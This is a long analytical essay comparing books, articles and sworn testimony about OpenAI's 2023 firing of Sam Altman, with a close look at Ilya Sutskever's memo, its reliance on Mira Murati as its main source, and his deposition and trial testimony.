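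Summaries of Hagey's excerpt also disagree about Toner's role. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says that Toner, Murati and Sutskever all began to document Altman's conduct. thezvi's *OpenAI #12* says that Sutskever collected the examples and that most of the supporting screenshots came from Murati. The second version is closer to Sutskever's later testimony that the independent directors asked him for screenshots.

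Most likely, the directors had lost much of their confidence in Altman by autumn 2023, and Sutskever and Murati then turned scattered doubts into a case for dismissal. This agrees with Toner's testimony that the decision began when Sutskever approached her. But so few people took part in the first conversations that Hagey's account and Toner's testimony may have the same source. Former directors also benefit from a story in which executives came to them, because it makes the firing look less like the work of outsiders who misunderstood the company. Murati also had a personal stake in her denial, because she still worked for Altman when she made it.

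Hao's book also puts Sutskever and Murati at the centre. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, wrote that it pins much of the responsibility on the pair, who acted too slowly and failed to win over other key executives. Neither OpenAI nor Sutskever responded to their request for comment, sent outside working hours, and they could not reach Murati.

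### Why the directors did not name Murati

Toner's testimony suggests that the directors gave so few reasons for the firing partly to protect Murati. Hagey had already reported this in March 2025, and thezvi called it the big new fact in her excerpt. The directors felt unable to reveal that much of their information had come from Murati, partly because they were counting on her support as interim chief executive.

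Murati's caution about Altman was understandable if Hagey's sources are right. They said he had brought the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with her until she agreed not to share her feedback with the board.

As thezvi pointed out, none of this explains why the directors were so guarded with Murati. In his reading of the excerpt, they asked her to take over the company without telling her why they had fired Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that she and other executives later gave the directors thirty minutes to explain themselves or resign, and threatened to quit as a group otherwise. If that is accurate, Murati was demanding an explanation that the directors had withheld to protect her.

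Toner complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team about her part in the decision. This complicates the picture, because it implies that Murati knew she had played a part. She may have known that her complaints had mattered without knowing what other evidence the directors had, or whether it would be enough to persuade the staff. In that case, it was reasonable for her to demand the rest of the evidence, but it was also convenient, because it left the directors to explain the decision.

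### The GPT-4 approvals and the test in India

Hagey's excerpt describes two disputes over the DSB, the joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft, more fully than McCauley's testimony does. Microsoft said in a statement of its safety policies that the two companies set up the DSB's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later used in products.

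The first dispute dates from winter 2022. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey's version adds how inaccurate Altman's statement was and who found out.

These details make the charge much easier to check, since a review body would normally keep a record of what it had approved. They don't establish what Altman believed. A subordinate could have misinformed him, or he could have counted approvals he expected soon as already granted. Either mistake would have been careless, because he was answering to the board on features that people inside the company considered controversial. Calling the statement a lie requires evidence that he knew better, such as a message telling him that two approvals were missing.

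The second dispute concerns a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran in India without the DSB's approval. Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about it. Summaries of the excerpt differ on his role in the test. In thezvi's version, Altman "allowed" it, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says only that Microsoft ran the test and that Altman failed to report it. If he gave permission, he helped break a rule his own company had agreed to, rather than only failing to report a test he learned of afterwards.

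The charge that Altman kept quiet about the Indian test has the better support. McCauley later agreed under oath that he had not disclosed it, and Hao separately reported that he had not been forthcoming about a breach of the DSB's protocols, probably the same event. Microsoft's policy statement says that the DSB did review GPT-4, but this doesn't contradict Hagey, because Microsoft could have run a limited test first and obtained a review before the wider launch. Microsoft describes review as coming before first release, which suggests that skipping it in India was more than a technicality.

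The blogger thezvi says that the version tested in India was Sydney, the chatbot persona that Microsoft later released in its Bing search engine. He argues that Sydney's conversations ended up in training data and may have permanently affected later AI models. His claim about these effects is speculation, and the directors' complaint does not depend on it.

Five of the six incidents that the lawyer put to McCauley also appear in thezvi's list of key facts from Hagey's excerpt. The lawyer may well have used the excerpt to prepare, so the overlap is weak evidence. McCauley's answers are better evidence because she had been on the board at the time, was under oath, and could have denied any of the incidents.

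### The mood inside OpenAI

Hao gives more attention to how people at OpenAI felt, especially Sutskever. Her adaptation for *The Atlantic* opens in summer 2023, when he told a group of new researchers that OpenAI would build a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Sutskever expected governments to covet the technology and thought the scientists behind it would need protection. One researcher at the meeting described this to Hao, and two other people confirmed that Sutskever often mentioned a bunker.

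Hao's account of Sutskever's doubts has more to do with the firing than the bunker that made headlines. People familiar with Sutskever's thinking told her that by the middle of 2023 he had begun to doubt whether OpenAI could reach AGI, or bear the responsibility for it with Altman in charge. He thought Altman's behaviour was slowing research and eroding any chance of sound decisions about safety. He eventually told three directors, presumably the independent ones, that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Fortune (2025), also drawing on Hao, reports that Murati told staff she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI".

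Hagey gives a more ordinary explanation for Sutskever's change of heart. She reported that Altman had promised both him and Jakub Pachocki that they could set the direction of research, and that the resulting conflict set the company back by months. Summarising her account, thezvi wrote that Sutskever then began looking for a way to replace Altman, while Al-Sibai, working from the same excerpt, wrote that he waited years for the right moment. Lawyers later questioned Sutskever under oath about some of Hagey's sentences, and his answers are better evidence than either summary.

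An unofficial summary of *Empire of AI* on Pedro Doria's wiki describes the staff's reaction to Altman's firing as confusion, then panic, then anger. Employees heard the news at almost the same time as the public. Some wondered whether Altman was running for office, and others suspected a personal scandal or a conflict of interest. At an all-staff meeting, Sutskever, Murati and other leaders gave no substantive answers.

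Hao and Hagey both thought that money also affected the staff. Hao wrote that some employees feared losing the chance to sell shares worth millions of dollars. Hagey agreed in an interview that TWiT recapped, adding that staff expected their shares to be worthless without Altman, who handled the relationships with investors. TWiT labels its recap as AI-created and human-edited, and the recap gives the wrong number of signatories to the employees' letter. But Hao reported the same motive from her own interviews, so the point doesn't depend on the recap.

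According to Hao, Sutskever began to waver almost at once, when he saw that OpenAI might fall apart, and he pleaded with the other directors to reconsider. Her account gives no sign that he had changed his mind about Altman's honesty, and the threat to the company was enough to explain his reversal.

### How much weight safety carried

Readers of the two books disagreed sharply about the role of AI safety in the firing. From Hagey's excerpt, thezvi concluded that it clearly had nothing to do with fears of an AI catastrophe or with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good and many of whose members worry about dangers from advanced AI. He thought Altman had simply lied to his directors and mistreated his employees. But according to the notes for an interview with Hagey on the podcast Keen On America, she attributed the firing to tensions between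 safety advocates and commercial interests. The Economist also saw a struggle between supporters of speed and supporters of caution throughout both books.

Hagey's excerpt may have added to the confusion. It opens with a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman that effective altruists had won over half the company and that "the safety people" would destroy OpenAI. thezvi didn't doubt that the conversation took place, but he objected that the scene would mislead readers who stopped early, since the rest of the article gave other reasons for the firing. He is not neutral, because he is very worried about AI and had argued since 2023 that safety was not the motive. His objection is still fair, because Thiel was not on the board and his warning is evidence of what Altman's friends feared.

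Hao's emphasis seems to have shifted. Within days of the firing, she and Charlie Warzel published an account in *The Atlantic* that the programmer Willison (2023) took as strong support for the theory that rapid commercialisation had clashed with cautious research. Her book gives much more space to Altman's conduct. According to Transformer, she calls habitual lying and manipulation by Altman, sometimes together with Brockman, the "bottom line". She still wrote that shortly before the firing he was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency".

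Hao's report that fear of AGI weighed heavily on Sutskever is probably accurate, because she doesn't share his beliefs and has little reason to exaggerate how far that fear influenced the people who fired Altman. Transformer criticises her for rejecting the whole idea of AGI and dismissing catastrophic risks as speculative.

Sutskever's remark about the button also shows why safety is so hard to separate from honesty here. Someone who expects AGI soon, and expects the head of OpenAI to control it, will find it much harder to excuse lies from whoever holds that job. According to Semafor, some directors read the internal memos this way. They thought Altman's job "entrusted him with the future of humanity" and that he was not trustworthy enough to hold it. A director could believe this without considering GPT-4 dangerous or wanting OpenAI to slow down.

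According to TWiT's recap, Hagey warned that "safety" is a slippery word. She recalled Altman defining AI safety roughly as a world that is better off with AI than without it. Under that definition, almost any disagreement at OpenAI could count as a dispute about safety.

### Complaints from before 2023

The three works also collected accusations from long before the crisis. Before OpenAI, Altman ran Loopt, a location-sharing startup that he sold in 2012 for $43 million. The Economist's review says his colleagues there twice tried to persuade the board to dismiss him, and that both books recount their doubts about his trustworthiness. Hagey's book says much of Loopt's senior management complained that he "sometimes said things that weren't true". Altman later ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, whose founders grew frustrated with the time he spent on OpenAI. According to The Economist,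 one of them, Jessica Livingston, fired him.

Hagey also quoted a Y Combinator partner who partly defended Altman. The partner called him moral and said he tried to do the right thing, but described him as "conflict avoidant" and so quick to act that he sometimes broke people's trust. This offers an innocent explanation for some of the incidents at OpenAI, since someone who avoids conflict might well promise the same job to two people. It works less well for the charge that Altman invented McCauley's opinion of Toner, because that would have created a conflict between directors.

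People at Loopt complained to their own board years before November 2023, when they could have had no stake in the events at OpenAI. OpenAI's directors are therefore very unlikely to have invented the general accusation to excuse a failed firing. The Loopt complaints don't help establish whether any particular charge from 2022 or 2023 is true.

Amodei's memos cover part of the period between Loopt and the crisis. He and other researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, so his notes on Altman predate Sutskever's by at least two years. Farrow and Marantz called the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". As records from the time, they show that a senior colleague was accusing Altman of dishonesty well before the 2023 firing, though a written accusation does not prove the conduct it describes. Both Amodei and Sutskever later led companies that compete with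 OpenAI. This cannot have altered what they wrote beforehand, but rivals of OpenAI have an obvious interest in such documents reaching the press.

### Unnamed sources and the limits of agreement

Transformer says that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book. This agreement supports the basic facts, especially since one author had Altman's cooperation and the other did not. But the two may have shared sources. Both relied heavily on people they did not name, and only a handful of people could have described the private conversations between Sutskever, Murati and the directors. If the same former director or executive spoke to both reporters, their agreement shows only that this person told both the same story.

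Unnamed sources are most troublesome when a book describes what someone thought. Hao attributes Sutskever's doubts about Altman to people familiar with his thinking. She cites two people for his belief that AGI was imminent but names only Geoffrey Hinton, his former doctoral adviser. Friends and colleagues can report what Sutskever told them, but they may have inferred the rest after seeing how he voted.

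According to Transformer, Hao wrote that Altman seemingly lied even while the board was confronting him about lying, but Toner later testified that the directors gave him no chance to tell his side before they fired him. Both statements can be true if the confrontation concerned a single earlier matter or took place during the negotiations over his return. Still, Hao's sentence could easily mislead readers into thinking that the board gave Altman a hearing before firing him.

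Reviewers mostly praised the reporting in both books and disagreed with some of the interpretation. Tim Wu, writing in *The New York Times* and quoted by the review aggregator Book Marks, called *The Optimist* "excellent and deeply reported". The Economist thought that Hagey explained away some of Altman's behaviour as dislike of conflict and Silicon Valley haste, and that Hao went too far in comparing AI companies to colonial empires. Transformer called Hao's reporting exemplary but her arguments scattered and often flimsy. Hao says at the outset that "this is not a corporate book", as RealClearBooks' *The True Threat of OpenAI* (2025) notes. Flaws in her wider case against the AI industry would not affect her findings about the five days in November.

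Hao interpreted Altman's motives, writing that he was trying "bit by bit" to cloud the directors' view and prevent them from ever being able to check him. But she cautioned that none of the more than 90 people she interviewed could say for certain what Altman believes, according to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*. This caution should apply to his plans for the board as much as to his views on AI.

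The blogger thezvi thinks Altman deserved to be fired but doubts that he was such a skilled schemer. He counts five of the nine directors at the start of 2023 as loyal to Altman, even without Sutskever. Altman let three of the five leave without replacing them, which someone with a careful plan to control the board is unlikely to have done. The count is generous, since it has to include Zilis, who had her own complaint about the release of ChatGPT. But Hao's theory of a deliberate campaign still has to explain why Altman let the board shrink until four people could remove him.

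## Ilya Sutskever's memo: its charges and its sources

The 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to the independent directors in autumn 2023 is the closest thing to a written case for firing Altman. Very few people have read it, and most of what the public knows comes from Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025, in which the memo was Exhibit 19. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had him confirm the accusations. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him how he knew they were true, and he repeatedly answered that Mira Murati had told him.

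Eddy presumably picked the pages she thought were weakest. Only about a dozen of the 52 come up in the published parts of the transcript, so the memo may contain better evidence than the items she chose.

### Who asked for it and how he sent it

Sutskever wrote the memo after the independent directors asked him for screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, but could not say when it was made. He testified that by then he already thought firing Altman was appropriate.

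Sutskever's memo was not a balanced review of Altman's leadership, and the directors had not asked for one. Sutskever said he was "pretty careful" about what he included, but he was collecting evidence for a conclusion he had already reached, so he had little reason to look for evidence against it.

Sutskever testified again at the trial on 11 May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) suggests that he built up a file over many months. In his deposition, however, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for a year, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* likewise reported that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Reuters probably merged the year of thinking with the document he produced at the end of it. Notes taken over a year, as events happened, would be better evidence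 than a collection that Sutskever assembled on request, mostly from another person's screenshots.

Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, by disappearing email. When Molo asked what he had feared would happen if it leaked, he said only that it was "a generalized concern". He thought he had probably shown Murati the finished memo, though he didn't definitely remember doing so, and he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI. So at most five people, including Sutskever, are known to have read it before the board fired Altman. Murati could have corrected mistakes in what she had told Sutskever, but none of the five was likely to defend Altman.

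### What he wrote

Sutskever opened the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. At the trial he confirmed that he had also described the result, which Fortune (2026) summarised as a loss of trust and productivity. Much of this concerns how Altman managed people, but the board's public statement of 17 November covered only the part about honesty.

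The deposition includes enough page numbers to show roughly how Sutskever arranged the rest of the memo. Eddy called the page stamped 529 "the second page in", so the memo starts at 528 and, if the numbers are consecutive, ends at 579. The table converts the stamped numbers to page numbers within the memo.

| Page | Heading or charge | Where Sutskever got it | Whom he did not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
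| 1 | "A consistent pattern of lying" | His own conclusion | Altman |
| 2 | Y Combinator pushed Altman out | Murati, repeating Brad Lightcap | Lightcap |
| 2 | Stripe, a payments company, "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
| 4 | "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" | Murati's screenshots | Jason Kwon |
| 13 onwards | "Pitting People Against Each Other" | Murati, for at least one example | Peter Welinder, named as a witness |
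| 21 | Altman's dealings with Jakub Pachocki | Partly his own experience | – |
| 37 | "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" | Partly Murati's screenshots | Diane Yoon |
| 38–39 | Murati's written review of Altman | Murati | – |
| 43 | Text messages between Altman and Brockman | Murati, he thought | – |

The memo's section on pitting people against each other includes two examples involving Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. The siblings left OpenAI for Anthropic at least two years before Sutskever wrote the memo, so both examples must describe events from before then.

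He labelled one of them "Daniela versus Mira", and testified that Murati had told him about it. The other, "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", concerned Dario Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Eddy asked why Sutskever blamed Altman for Amodei's demands. Sutskever answered that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected them. He thought the demands were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright, although he admitted that he didn't know precisely what they were.

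This second example is a complaint about indecision. Leaving such a demand unanswered could keep colleagues at odds, which a chief executive might find useful, but it fits just as well with the Y Combinator partner's description of Altman as someone who avoids conflict. Sutskever was also an interested party, since by his own label he was on the opposite side of the dispute from Amodei.

Ronan Farrow told a more damaging story about the Amodeis in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Farrow said that Altman accused the siblings of working against him and claimed to have heard this from another executive. When that executive came into the room and denied saying it, Altman denied having made the claim. If the story is accurate, Altman contradicted himself in front of witnesses, which is much harder to excuse than indecision. It is unclear whether this is the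 episode Sutskever meant by "Daniela versus Mira".

The section on retaliation concerns meetings between Altman and Murati that Diane Yoon, OpenAI's head of human resources, attended. Hagey had already reported on these meetings. Both accounts could easily have come from Murati, in which case their agreement shows only that her story stayed the same.

### How much came from Murati

Sutskever testified that "most or all" of the screenshots came from Murati, and that he "fully believed" what she told him. He did not speak to Lightcap, Kwon or Yoon about the events he had named them in. When Eddy asked why he had not checked the claim about Stripe with Brockman, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him, and gave the same answer about the other people he named.

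The risk of tipping off Altman would have been a better explanation for not checking, but Sutskever did not give it in the published testimony. He seems to have trusted Murati so completely that checking didn't occur to him.

When Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon had been OpenAI's general counsel at the time, Sutskever said he could not remember Kwon's title. This small detail suggests that he did little checking.

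Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to certain people, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, who worked on research at OpenAI. He told Eddy that he did not know whether anyone had followed these suggestions and that he had never discussed them with the other directors. To his knowledge, no director spoke to Welinder. The independent directors could have contacted people without telling him. They did speak to Murati directly, but she was already the memo's main source, so this was not an independent check.

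Relying on Murati as the main source weakens some of the memo's items much more than others. The text messages between Altman and Brockman don't depend much on her honesty. She could have left out messages that gave the context, but if the screenshot is genuine, the words in it are theirs. Sutskever did not explain how she came to have a private exchange between two other people. The charge of retaliation depends more heavily on her, though she was in the meetings. On Y Combinator and Stripe, she was repeating what she had heard, and as far as the testimony shows, she had seen nothing herself at either company.

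Farrow and Marantz reported in 2026 that Sutskever's memos drew on Slack messages and human resources documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Companies keep copies of such material, so investigators with access to OpenAI's records could later have compared the screenshots with the originals. The use of human resources documents seems at odds with Toner's admission that the directors never pulled Altman's or Brockman's personnel files. The directors probably saw the documents that came with the memos, such as Murati's review of Altman, and did not ask for more.

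### The claim about Y Combinator

On the second page, Sutskever wrote that Altman "was pushed out from YC [Y Combinator] for similar behaviors". The behaviours he meant were creating chaos, starting many new projects and setting people against each other, which led Altman to manage the firm badly. If Altman had lost an earlier job for the same reasons, the directors would have had much less cause to think that the complaints at OpenAI came from a clash of personalities or a bad year. The claim also came early enough in the memo to affect how they read the rest.

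Sutskever had heard it from Murati, who was recounting a conversation with Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap whether Murati had understood him correctly. His testimony also does not establish how Lightcap knew, so Lightcap may have heard it from someone else. Sutskever did mention the conversation with Lightcap in the memo, so an attentive director could have seen that he was not writing from personal knowledge.

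Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has denied the claim several times. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) reproduces his 2024 statement, which says that Altman ran both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. According to Graham, when OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, his wife, Livingston, told Altman that Y Combinator should find someone else if he was going to work full-time at OpenAI, and Altman agreed. Graham wrote that they would have been equally happy for Altman to stay and find another chief executive for OpenAI.

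Graham had earlier told a reporter that if anyone "fired" Altman, it was Livingston, but that "fired" was the wrong word because Altman had agreed immediately. This may help explain why The Economist wrote that Livingston fired him while Graham insists that nobody did.

By contrast, Farrow and Marantz report, in passages quoted by Daring Fireball, that several partners were so frustrated with Altman by 2018 that they complained to Graham. He and Livingston had a frank conversation with Altman, and Graham then told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. The reporters based this account on interviews with several of the firm's founders and partners and on documents from the time. They also report that Graham once told colleagues that before Altman's removal "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Altman says he was never fired and did not resist leaving.

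Public records show that Altman's exit was untidy. A blog post in May 2019 announced a new president and said that Altman was becoming chairman. A few months later somebody edited it to say that he had stepped away from any formal position, and that line later disappeared. A filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission still listed him as chairman in 2021, which Altman says he learned only much later. These records fit the report that he was slow to give up his role, but they don't show why the partners wanted him to leave.

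Graham answered the article in April 2026. He said the remark about lying came from a conversation after Altman resigned, in which a partner told him that some of the partners had been unhappy. Graham recalled replying that Altman had told him all the partners were happy, so Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us". He added that presidents of Y Combinator tend to say the partners are happy, and that Altman's successor said so too and was also mistaken.

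The two accounts conflict most directly on when Graham learned that partners were unhappy. If partners complained to him in 2018, as Farrow and Marantz report, he can hardly have first found out after Altman resigned. He may have forgotten the earlier complaints, the partners may misremember when they complained, or there may have been several conversations. The documents the reporters saw could perhaps settle this, but readers have only the reporters' description of them.

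The accounts of whether Altman had a real choice differ less than Graham's denials suggest. Graham told Farrow and Marantz that he and Livingston had no legal power to fire anyone and could only "apply moral pressure", so he concedes that there was some pressure. OpenAI had already announced that Altman would be its chief executive, so asking him to choose between the jobs was in practice very close to asking him to leave Y Combinator.

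Daring Fireball points out that Graham has denied removing Altman but has not said he thinks Altman is honest. This doesn't establish much, because Graham was answering a specific claim about his own actions. He also said he kept correcting the record because false accounts of what he did annoyed him, not to defend Altman.

Sutskever was partly right that Y Combinator pushed Altman out, although people who were there still dispute whether he was pushed. There is much less support for the reasons Sutskever gave. The published complaints concern the time Altman spent on OpenAI and, in Farrow and Marantz's account, whether the partners could trust him. The first complaint fits the remark about too many projects reasonably well. But neither Graham nor the partners, as quoted, accuse Altman of setting people against each other at Y Combinator, the detail that made the precedent look so much like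 the situation at OpenAI. A story about an overstretched and distrusted president could easily have gained that detail as it passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever, since each of them knew what Altman's critics at OpenAI were saying about him. Nobody has shown that this happened, but Sutskever might have been able to rule it out by calling Lightcap.

### The Brockman memo

Sutskever also wrote a similar memo criticising Greg Brockman, known as the Brockman memo, and sent it to the board. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) mistakenly names Brockman as the memo's author.

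MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reports that Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI in July 2025 to hand over documents on Altman's dismissal. That ruling allowed Musk's lawyers to ask about both memos, but they did not have the Brockman memo when they questioned Sutskever that October. Molo asked whether a version still existed, and Sutskever said that various lawyers had a copy. His lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, stopped him from saying which lawyers other than his own had one.

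At the end of the deposition, the two lawyers argued about who was to blame for the memo not having been produced. Agnolucci said that Musk's side had known about it and had never asked for it. Judge Hixson disagreed, reasoning that the public knew only that the memo deleted itself, so Musk's lawyers had no grounds to think a copy survived until Sutskever told them. He ordered Sutskever to produce the memo and to sit for a second deposition about his financial stake in OpenAI.

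According to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*, Sutskever's lawyers called the order clearly erroneous and offered to let the other side review the memo under strict confidentiality. Musk asked the court to hold Sutskever in contempt. Hixson declined because his order had set no firm deadline, but he gave Sutskever until 5 November. On 31 October the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, upheld the order. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025) quotes her as writing that OpenAI's board had reviewed the memo before firing Altman.

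Her remark shows that the directors also had a written case against Brockman when they removed him as chairman the same day. Its contents are largely unknown. The claim about Stripe reveals little about them, because Sutskever put it in the memo on Altman, and the published testimony contains nothing to support it beyond Murati's word.

The existence of two memos also explains why the reported page counts differ. The document that Molo showed Sutskever was 52 pages long and concerned Altman. The roughly 70 pages that Farrow and Marantz reported in April 2026 were Sutskever's memos on both Altman and Brockman, according to IBTimes UK. If both figures are right, the Brockman memo is 18 pages long, give or take a few. The more than 200 pages that Farrow mentioned when he announced the article were documents connected with another colleague.

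### Whether either memo is public

Neither memo appears to have been released in full. The Altman memo was Exhibit 19 in a deposition that Sutskever's lawyers designated for attorneys' eyes only. The parties agreed that anyone with a copy could keep it for only three days, though Agnolucci had wanted the copies back before people left the room. The order on the Brockman memo required Sutskever only to give it to Musk's lawyers.

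The public has seen only fragments of the memos. The lawyers read headings and sentences from the Altman memo into the record, Sutskever confirmed some of its wording in open court, and Farrow and Marantz drew on the memos for their article. Farrow told WNYC Studios that the memos had "never been made public" before and were "now in there", but the article covers Altman's whole career and does not reproduce all 70 pages of documents. Only a small group can check what Sutskever wrote before or after the sentences that the lawyers and reporters chose.

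### An indictment or a list of leads

Eddy's questions supported an unflattering view of the Altman memo. Sutskever wanted Altman gone, and he filled the memo mostly with material from Murati, who had her own grievance against Altman. He asked nobody else whether it was true, and he included damaging stories about events that neither he nor Murati had witnessed. The directors then fired Altman and put Murati in his place, although nothing in Sutskever's testimony suggests that she supplied the material to get the job.

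Parts of the memo fit a more generous view, that Sutskever was giving the directors documents to investigate. He named a witness, suggested people to talk to and mentioned that the Y Combinator story came through Lightcap. He said he had wanted to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". The directors had the authority to demand records and interview staff, and could have treated every page as a lead.

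Marantz, speaking to WNYC Studios, described the memos much as Sutskever did. He said he and Farrow had found no smoking gun, only an accumulation of small, detailed patterns of behaviour. An accumulation can be persuasive when the pieces come from different people, who are unlikely to share the same mistake or grudge. If one person supplies most of the pieces, a bias in that person's account can affect all of them. Adding pages doesn't correct that bias, so this memo's length made it look stronger than it was.

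The general accusation does not depend on Murati alone, however. Altman's colleagues at Loopt had said similar things years earlier, as had Dario Amodei in his own notes. Murati also stood by the core of her complaint in video testimony for the trial, saying that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government. But her reports about other people were still secondhand.

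Sutskever's memo could have served as a list of leads, but the directors seem to have used much of it as proof. He shares the blame, because he recommended people to interview and then supported the firing without finding out whether anyone had interviewed them. He later called the process that led to Altman's removal "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

Sutskever came closest to criticising the memo itself when Eddy asked about one of its best-known items, the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. He did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB. He said he had believed at the time that he knew Altman's position, and realised only in hindsight that his knowledge was secondhand. Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters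 like this". He added that secondhand knowledge could be very useful, but that it was "an invitation for further investigation".

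## Ilya Sutskever's testimony: motive, timing and change of side

Much of what Sutskever wrote about Altman was secondhand, but he is the best available source on when he first wanted Altman gone, why, and what had made him change sides by Monday. He has answered questions about this under oath at least twice, in his deposition of 1 October 2025 and in court on 11 May 2026.

### How much of his testimony is public

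The published text of the deposition covers pages 128 to 132, 166 to 168, 300 to 312 and 349 to 353. That is 26 pages of a transcript at least 353 pages long.

Page 132 of the deposition breaks off as Molo, Musk's lawyer, starts to read out a sentence from Hagey's article about the firing, and the next 33 pages are missing. When the text resumes, Molo is asking about the Saturday after the firing. On page 168 he asks why the board agreed to resign and take Altman back. Sutskever asks whether Molo means the board's reasons or his own, and the text stops before he gives either. The public part of the deposition therefore doesn't explain Sutskever's change of side, and the explanation has to come from the trial.

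Sutskever testified in court for about an hour, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Musk's lawyers called him but asked to treat him as a hostile witness because he owned part of OpenAI. That would have let them ask leading questions, which lawyers normally can't ask a witness they have called. Gonzalez Rogers refused but gave both sides extra leeway because of Sutskever's "unique position". Reporters published short quotations and paraphrases, so it is sometimes unclear whether a phrase was his own or a lawyer's, and which question he was answering.

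### How long he had wanted Altman removed

In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever how long he had been planning to propose Altman's removal. He said "planning" was the wrong word, because removal hadn't seemed feasible. Asked how long he had been considering it, he said at least a year.

Sutskever had been waiting until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". This happened after several directors left in quick succession, although he couldn't remember who they were or why they had gone. Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd all left in 2023, which reduced the votes needed for a majority from five to four. Sutskever didn't say which of them he had counted as Altman's friends.

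Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* repeated the Reuters headline's claim that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman. But according to the Reuters story itself, he confirmed that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, which matches the deposition.

*Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (Piedmont Exedra, 2026) reports that Sutskever again told the court that other directors had asked for the memo. If compiling it had taken a year, they would have had to ask him in autumn 2022, when by his own account there was no realistic chance of removing Altman. He very probably told the court that he had considered the removal for a year or more and then compiled the memo when asked.

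A post that thezvi quoted, written after the deposition became public, said Sutskever had plotted with Murati for over a year. The deposition doesn't support this, since he denied having planned anything while removal seemed impossible. But Reuters reports that he said in court that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". The quote is only a fragment of his answer, and he may have meant that they had long discussed Altman's leadership and only later his removal.

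A year before the firing, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and Altman had not yet tried to remove D'Angelo and Toner or made his alleged false statement about GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever was therefore considering Altman's removal before most of the incidents the directors later cited. Those incidents may have strengthened his view, but they can't have created it. He already doubted that Altman should be in charge when he assessed the events of 2023.

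### Two sentences from Hagey's article

Eddy read Sutskever two sentences from Hagey's *Wall Street Journal* article and asked whether they were true. This gives readers an unusual chance to check reporting based on unnamed sources against sworn testimony from the person it describes.

Sutskever confirmed one sentence, that he had been waiting for the board's dynamics to allow Altman to be replaced as chief executive. He corrected the other, that he was astounded by the reaction to the firing because he had expected employees to cheer. He said he hadn't expected them to cheer, but hadn't expected them "to feel strongly either way". In the published answer he doesn't address whether he was astounded, though he was almost certainly surprised, since he had expected indifference and the employees revolted.

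Sutskever said that he had not spoken to Hagey and didn't know who had. He also told Molo he was not familiar with the article. His confirmation is therefore some evidence for her account, because he wasn't repeating a story he had given her himself. Her source knew, or correctly guessed, an intention that Sutskever can't have shared widely. A friend or colleague describing his hopes afterwards could easily have made the mistake about the cheering.

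Hagey was right about what Sutskever was waiting for and less accurate about what he felt. This suggests that the books may be less reliable about people's feelings, though the evidence is only two sentences, both chosen by Eddy.

The correction also makes the board's silence a little easier to understand, since a director who thought the staff wouldn't much mind losing their chief executive would have little reason to prepare a detailed explanation for them. No published testimony establishes that the other three directors made the same assumption.

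### His stated reasons and the Pachocki episode

In court, Sutskever gave a practical reason for supporting the firing. He said that a company whose executives are misinformed is poorly placed to achieve "any grand goal". Reuters reported that he included the creation of safe AGI among such goals. In her live notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Lopatto (2026) recorded him as saying that lying and setting executives against each other had caused OpenAI to lose trust and a great deal of productivity, and had made it harder to create safe AGI.

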